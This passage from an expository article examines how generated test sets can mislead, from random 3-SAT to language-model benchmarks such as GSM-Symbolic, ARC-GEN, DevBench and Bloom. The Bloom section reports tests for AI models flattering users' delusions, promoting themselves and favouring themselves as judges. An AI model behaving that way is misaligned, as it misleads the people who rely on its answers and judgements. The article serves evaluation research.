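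This kind of training can make a ranking misleading. On the main ArgGYM benchmark, the trained model scored 52.7%, compared with 39.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the same family with almost seven times as many parameters. The outside tests provide little evidence that the smaller model is generally better at weighing conflicting arguments, but a reader who didn't know about the training might conclude that from the benchmark scores.

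New instances therefore protect a test against memorised answers but not against training on its generator. Lacombe and colleagues, who call their data immune to contamination, have also released 11 million examples for training. *EnigmaForge* acknowledges the risk more openly, noting that a laboratory could train on its generator and overfit to the patterns in its puzzles. Keeping the hardest levels out of the training data doesn't solve the problem, since Qwen3.5-4B gained 32 points on levels excluded from its training. It scored higher on those levels after training than it had on the whole test before, so the difficulty measured before training no longer applied to it.

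## What the cases share and where the comparison with SAT research fails

In all eight cases, changing a generator setting also changed something the experimenters had not intended or had not accounted for.

| Case | Parameter | Hidden change | Conclusion that went too far | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-density SAT | chance of including a variable | formulas gain many solutions or empty clauses | SAT is easy on average | fix the clause length, test near the threshold |
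| Random CSPs, Models A to D | number of variables | flawed variables appear | thresholds seen at small sizes hold at large ones | flawless generators, Model RB |
| Planted 3-SAT | clause density | signs reveal more of the solution | planted formulas are as hard as ordinary ones | balance the signs |
| RuleTaker and SimpleLogic | number and depth of rules | rule count predicts the answer | the model has learned to reason | test with a second sampling method |
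| 3-SAT for language models | clause density | share of satisfiable formulas falls | lower accuracy means weaker reasoning | balance the labels, report both kinds separately |
| GSM-Symbolic | names and numbers | numbers get larger | models only replay steps from training | match the ranges, let code do the arithmetic |
| Illusion of Thinking | puzzle size *N* | solution length, boat size and solvability | reasoning collapses at a certain complexity | vary one property at a time, check solvability |
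| Tests with difficulty levels | level number | several features change together | a level is equally hard for every model | publish several models' accuracy per level |

Mathematicians could usually prove what had gone wrong in the three cases from SAT and constraint research. Later analysis of the five language-model cases often left several possible explanations, partly because language tasks lack much of what makes random 3-SAT easy to analyse.

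### An agreed set of instances and a threshold

For a given number of variables and clauses, the set of possible 3-SAT formulas is fixed. Renaming the variables, or swapping true and false throughout, turns one formula into another with the same number of solutions, so researchers have no reason to favour particular variables or signs. They therefore draw all clauses with equal probability. Two laboratories that each generate formulas with 200 variables and 854 clauses sample the same population.

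School maths problems have no such set. Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions for GSM-Symbolic, then names and number ranges for each. Another team could choose differently and just as reasonably claim to be testing school maths.

A threshold also requires an agreed way to make instances larger. In random 3-SAT, the number of variables grows while the clause density stays fixed. There is no agreed way to enlarge the question about Sophie's toys. She could own more kinds of toy, own more of each kind or go shopping more often, and each change would probably make the question harder in a different way.

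Researchers on constraint problems even have a scale that works across several types of problem. Gomes and Walsh describe a quantity called *constrainedness*,

κ = 1 − log₂(expected number of solutions) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of bits needed to write down a solution. κ is 0 if every assignment is a solution and 1 if the expected number of solutions is one. For random 3-SAT it equals 0.193 times the clause density, which gives 0.82 at the threshold. For the earlier Model B example with 20 variables and a tightness of 0.38, it is 0.99. Experimenters have also found transitions near κ = 1 in graph colouring, number partitioning and route planning.

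This scale can't separate easy sums from hard ones in the addition test. Every sum has exactly one answer, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so κ is 1 for both 2 + 2 and the sum of two 100-digit numbers. For a request to summarise a report, nobody can count the solutions. Even in SAT, where κ is well defined, the difficulty peak depends partly on the solver.

### What "uniform" means

Some language tasks do have an obvious numerical setting, but a tester still has to choose which quantity to draw evenly. Suppose a Tower of Hanoi test covers solutions of up to 4,095 moves, the number needed for 12 disks. One tester draws the number of disks evenly from 1 to 12. Another draws the number of moves evenly from 1 to 4,095 and asks for that many opening moves of the 12-disk puzzle, much as Raju and Netrapalli did with ten disks. The last row of the table gives the expected score of the earlier hypothetical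 model that gets 99.9% of its moves right.

| | Disks drawn evenly | Moves drawn evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with at most 63 moves | 50% | 1.5% |
| Tests with more than 2,047 moves | 8.3% | 50% |
| Expected score | 72% | 24% |

If one tester samples Tower of Hanoi puzzles evenly by number of disks and another samples them evenly by number of moves, both can truthfully report that they sampled uniformly. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so sampling evenly by disks produces mostly tests with short solutions. Neither method is the natural default, since counting disks suits a tester who cares about the puzzle as people know it, and counting moves suits one who cares about how long a model can work without a mistake.

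Drawing every instance with equal probability is also a choice of weighting, and it can make nearly all the test instances the largest size, as it did in SimpleLogic. Random 3-SAT avoids this problem only while the number of variables and the clause density stay fixed, because a tester who mixes densities has to choose how to weight them.

### Equal tasks that differ in familiarity

A conventional solver usually does no better on a formula for having solved a similar one before, but a language model may do much better on problems that resemble its training data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do better on common tasks and common text because they had been trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.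 A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced a different sentence, about the apocalypse.

The size of the shift would look like a harmless setting to the designer of a cipher generator, since every shift takes the same steps to undo. If the generator drew evenly from all 25 shifts, only 4% of its messages would use the familiar shift.

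GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% and 53%. Random generators tend to produce unlikely text, so a test built from scrambled words could understate how well a model handles ordinary sentences.

Newer models are less sensitive to familiarity, but the degree of sensitivity varies greatly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks from eight domains, including moving blocks and delivering packages. The model reads a formal description of the possible actions, the starting position and the goal, then has to write a sequence of actions that reaches it. A second version replaced all the names, such as "drive" for an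 action, with random strings. The table gives the number of tasks solved. Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planner, which the change of names doesn't affect.

| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

If the two sets of results were independent samples, GPT-5's loss of 53 tasks would be about four standard errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 about one. The original names clearly helped GPT-5, but the evidence that they helped Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solves 11 more tasks than the planner with the original names but three fewer with the new ones, so changing the names reverses their ranking.

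Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning often identified a known puzzle, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from its structure alone in four of the eight domains. But the model solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, so recognising the puzzle probably doesn't explain why it did so well with random names. It also reasoned for longer on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may account for some of the loss.

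Slightly changing the rules can hurt model performance more than changing the names. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) presented the same random instances as textbook problems, as everyday stories and in an inverted form. In one textbook graph colouring problem, linked nodes need different colours, and the links join nodes 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. Two colours are enough, one for nodes 1 and 2 and one for nodes 3 and 4. In the everyday story, a teacher splits four students into groups without putting friends together. The inverted form removes the original links, links all the other pairs and requires different colours for nodes *without* a link, so the same colouring is still correct.

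DeepSeek-R1 solved all of the textbook colouring problems in the main data set, about 97% of the everyday versions and 38% of the inverted ones. GPT-4o, when prompted to reason step by step, fell from 60.7% on the textbook problems to 1.3% on the inverted ones. When the prompt included a worked example, only about a tenth of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems, across the study's three problem types, would have been right for the textbook version, so the model wasn't simply overlooking the changed rule.

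These figures make the pattern look more regular than it is. On the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, R1 did 4.6 points better on the inverted form. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's failed attempts made without code and found that 93 had run out of tokens before settling on an answer. R1 might therefore have solved some of the unfamiliar versions with more tokens.

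### Equal logic in different words

Two statements with the same logical content can require different amounts of work, whether or not they are familiar. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) describes a rule-reasoning test that keeps the facts the same but replaces the original rules with logically equivalent ones. Even advanced models became substantially less accurate and answered equivalent versions inconsistently.

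One standard equivalence turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". In a SAT formula both become the same clause, "not A, or B", so a solver receives the same input either way. In English they are different sentences, and they differ in how B follows from A. The first rule gives B in one step, while the second needs an indirect argument (if B were false, A would be false too). A model may therefore do worse on the second version because of the extra step rather than the unusual wording.

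The wording of the question at the end of a problem can affect accuracy as much as the rules do. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares 29 models on several ways of asking whether a conclusion follows. Average accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% on the five affirmative forms, but between 29.2% and 58.4% on the negated forms. Accuracy was lowest on "does it not follow", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower than on the other negated forms.

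That is a huge drop for such strong models, and part of it may come from an ambiguity in English that SAT formulas don't have. "Does it not follow that she is home?" can be a neutral question about whether the conclusion fails to follow, but people also use it rhetorically to mean that the conclusion does follow. A model that reads the question rhetorically would answer "yes" where the scoring expects "no", even if it had the logic right.

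Presentation also affects how well both people and models do on a task. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) finds large differences in accuracy between equivalent statements of a task, in experiments with eight models and eight benchmarks. It also cites psychological research from the 1970s and 1980s in which people found some versions of a puzzle much harder than others with the same structure. A gap between two versions therefore shows that a score depends on presentation, but it doesn't show that the test-taker cannot reason.

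### Random and industrial formulas

SAT researchers had a similar problem. The formulas that engineers and planners need to solve differ greatly from random ones, and a solver that does well on one kind can do badly on the other.

One measure of the difference is the size of a formula's *backdoor*, a set of variables which, once they have the right values, leave a formula that a fast procedure such as propagation can solve. According to Gomes and Walsh, a backdoor in random 3-SAT appears to contain roughly 30% of the variables. A formula from a logistics planning problem had nearly 7,000 variables but a backdoor of only 12, fewer than the 15 or so expected in a random formula with 50 variables.

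Anyone who knew those 12 variables could solve the planning formula by trying at most 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of values. For a random formula of the same size, the backdoor would contain about 2,100 variables, with around 10⁶³² combinations. Finding a smallest backdoor is usually impractical, but a solver that makes some random choices and frequently restarts may find a small one by chance.

Clause density is also a poor guide to such formulas. Another logistics formula has 843 variables and 7,301 clauses, or 8.7 clauses per variable, which is about twice the threshold for random 3-SAT. A random 3-SAT formula at that density would almost certainly be unsatisfiable, but this one has a solution and a backdoor of at most 16 variables.

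Gomes and Walsh suggest that backdoors may explain why the systematic solvers of 2006 could handle very large real-world formulas but had made little progress on hard random ones. Similarly, in the SAT competitions, local search solvers have often won the contests for random formulas, while systematic solvers that learn clauses from dead ends have dominated the industrial contests. The second place that Si and colleagues' simple solver took on random formulas is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on industrial ones.

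Researchers responded by building generators with more realistic structure. Toby Walsh found that the networks behind many real search problems are "small worlds", in which a node's neighbours tend to be linked to one another and any two nodes are only a few steps apart. Solvers can occasionally take extremely long to colour random networks of this kind, although restarts remove the problem. Another method, called morphing, mixes a random problem with a structured one. Adding even a little structure to a random problem, or a little randomness to a structured one, can mislead a solver's guesses, so results on the two pure types may not predict results on the mixture.

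Neither SAT research nor language-task evaluation has an agreed distribution of real-world instances, so the comparison between them is stronger than it first seems. But random and industrial formulas share a format, so researchers can run the same solver on both and compare them using the same quantities, such as backdoor size. Measuring how closely a generated test resembles real use is harder for most language tasks.

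### Generators with no numerical settings

Some designers avoid deciding which distribution is right by imitating an existing set of problems. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) does this for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw a green border around each of three pink rectangles and fill any holes in them with yellow. Most puzzles come with only three to five examples.

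ARC-GEN has a separate small program for each of the 400 puzzles in the original training set. Moffitt warns that such a program can easily be too narrow. For one puzzle, if the program only produced rectangles without holes, a solution that never used yellow would pass every test. As a safeguard, each program includes the settings that reproduce all the original examples. Requiring such settings would have caught the GSM-Symbolic template whose ranges exclude the original question about Sophie's toys.

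A generator can also be too broad for its purpose. RE-ARC, an earlier generator for the same 400 puzzles, deliberately allows more variety, such as different numbers of rectangles, other colours and other grid sizes. Moffitt ran another team's solution programs for 108 of the puzzles on examples from both generators. The programs passed on all 108 puzzles with ARC-GEN, but on only four with RE-ARC. The RE-ARC result is misleadingly low for someone checking solutions to the original puzzles, but it may be the more useful one for someone interested in the most general form of each rule.

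Reproducing the original examples proves that a generator can produce them, but not that it produces similar examples at the right rate. Three to five examples are too few to establish how often a rectangle should have a hole. ARC-GEN's frequencies therefore still depend on its designer's judgement, even though they follow the originals more closely than RE-ARC's do.

When a language model writes the problems, its tendencies become part of the distribution. For example, models may do better on problems written by a model from the same company. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *DevBench*, a set of 1,800 code-completion problems. They first analysed records of over a billion real code completions to find six types of task that programmers often need and models often get wrong. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 then each wrote 684 candidate problems from the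 same prompts. Automatic checks and human reviewers removed 252 of the 2,052 candidates.

The team used a statistical model to estimate whether the nine tested models did better on problems from their own company's generator, after allowing for differences between models, generators, languages, task types and answer lengths. The effect was small and not statistically significant. Rankings based on each generator's problems also agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.91, but close competitors could still trade places. With nine models, swapping four pairs of neighbours would give a correlation of 0.93, and the top two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were only 0.2 percentage points apart.

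This check can detect favouritism towards one company's models but not a bias that all three generators share, for example if they all write tidier code than people do. Kumarappan and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out such effects. Their reviewers did look for this problem, and they rejected candidates most often for being oversimplified or too much like a textbook.

Basing the test on real use did not determine how the languages were weighted either. Python and JavaScript account for about 55% of the recorded completions, but each of the six languages has 300 problems, a sixth of the test. Kumarappan and colleagues chose equal numbers to make comparisons between languages more reliable, and they state that the test is not a proportional sample of real use.

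A designer can also ask a model for "hard" problems, but the word is not a calibrated setting. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o write 385 programming problems that were meant to be hard, and GPT-4o later rated 384 of them medium. Their actual difficulty would still have to be measured, because GPT-4o was a poor judge of difficulty and also rated 83% of the genuinely hard problems from a programming website as easy.

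Tests of behaviour differ most from random 3-SAT. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that starts from a short description of a behaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions. One model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, another plays the user and any software tools, and a third rates the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main score is the share of conversations rated 7 or higher. A configuration file called the *seed* holds the description, any example conversations and the choice of models.

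The same description can lead to quite different tests depending on which model writes the questions. When Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. The model that runs the conversation also affects the results. In one experiment, the team instructed a model to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation and compared its ratings with those of the same model without the instruction. The gap was about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations and about 6 points when the other models did.

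Nobody knows the true rate of such a behaviour, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models they had instructed to behave in ten unusual ways. Bloom clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. These results show that Bloom can detect strong differences, but its scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in everyday use, because its scenarios are designed to provoke that behaviour.

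Rankings can also depend on the configuration. The team ranked four Claude models by how strongly they favoured themselves as judges, and measured the agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.66 when they changed the number of example conversations and 0.63 when they changed the conversation length, but only 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. With only four models, agreement of 0.38 could easily arise by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the least biased in nearly every configuration, so its place is more trustworthy than the order of the other three.

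Gupta and colleagues advise users to publish the seed with every score. This is the nearest equivalent to stating the number of variables and clauses in a SAT problem, but it specifies the test much less precisely, because the same seed can produce new scenarios each time and the conversation adapts to the model under test. Two models may therefore face different questions. Bloom is also unsuitable for experiments that change exactly one word between cases, although it can give every model the same fixed prompts when each test is a single question and answer.
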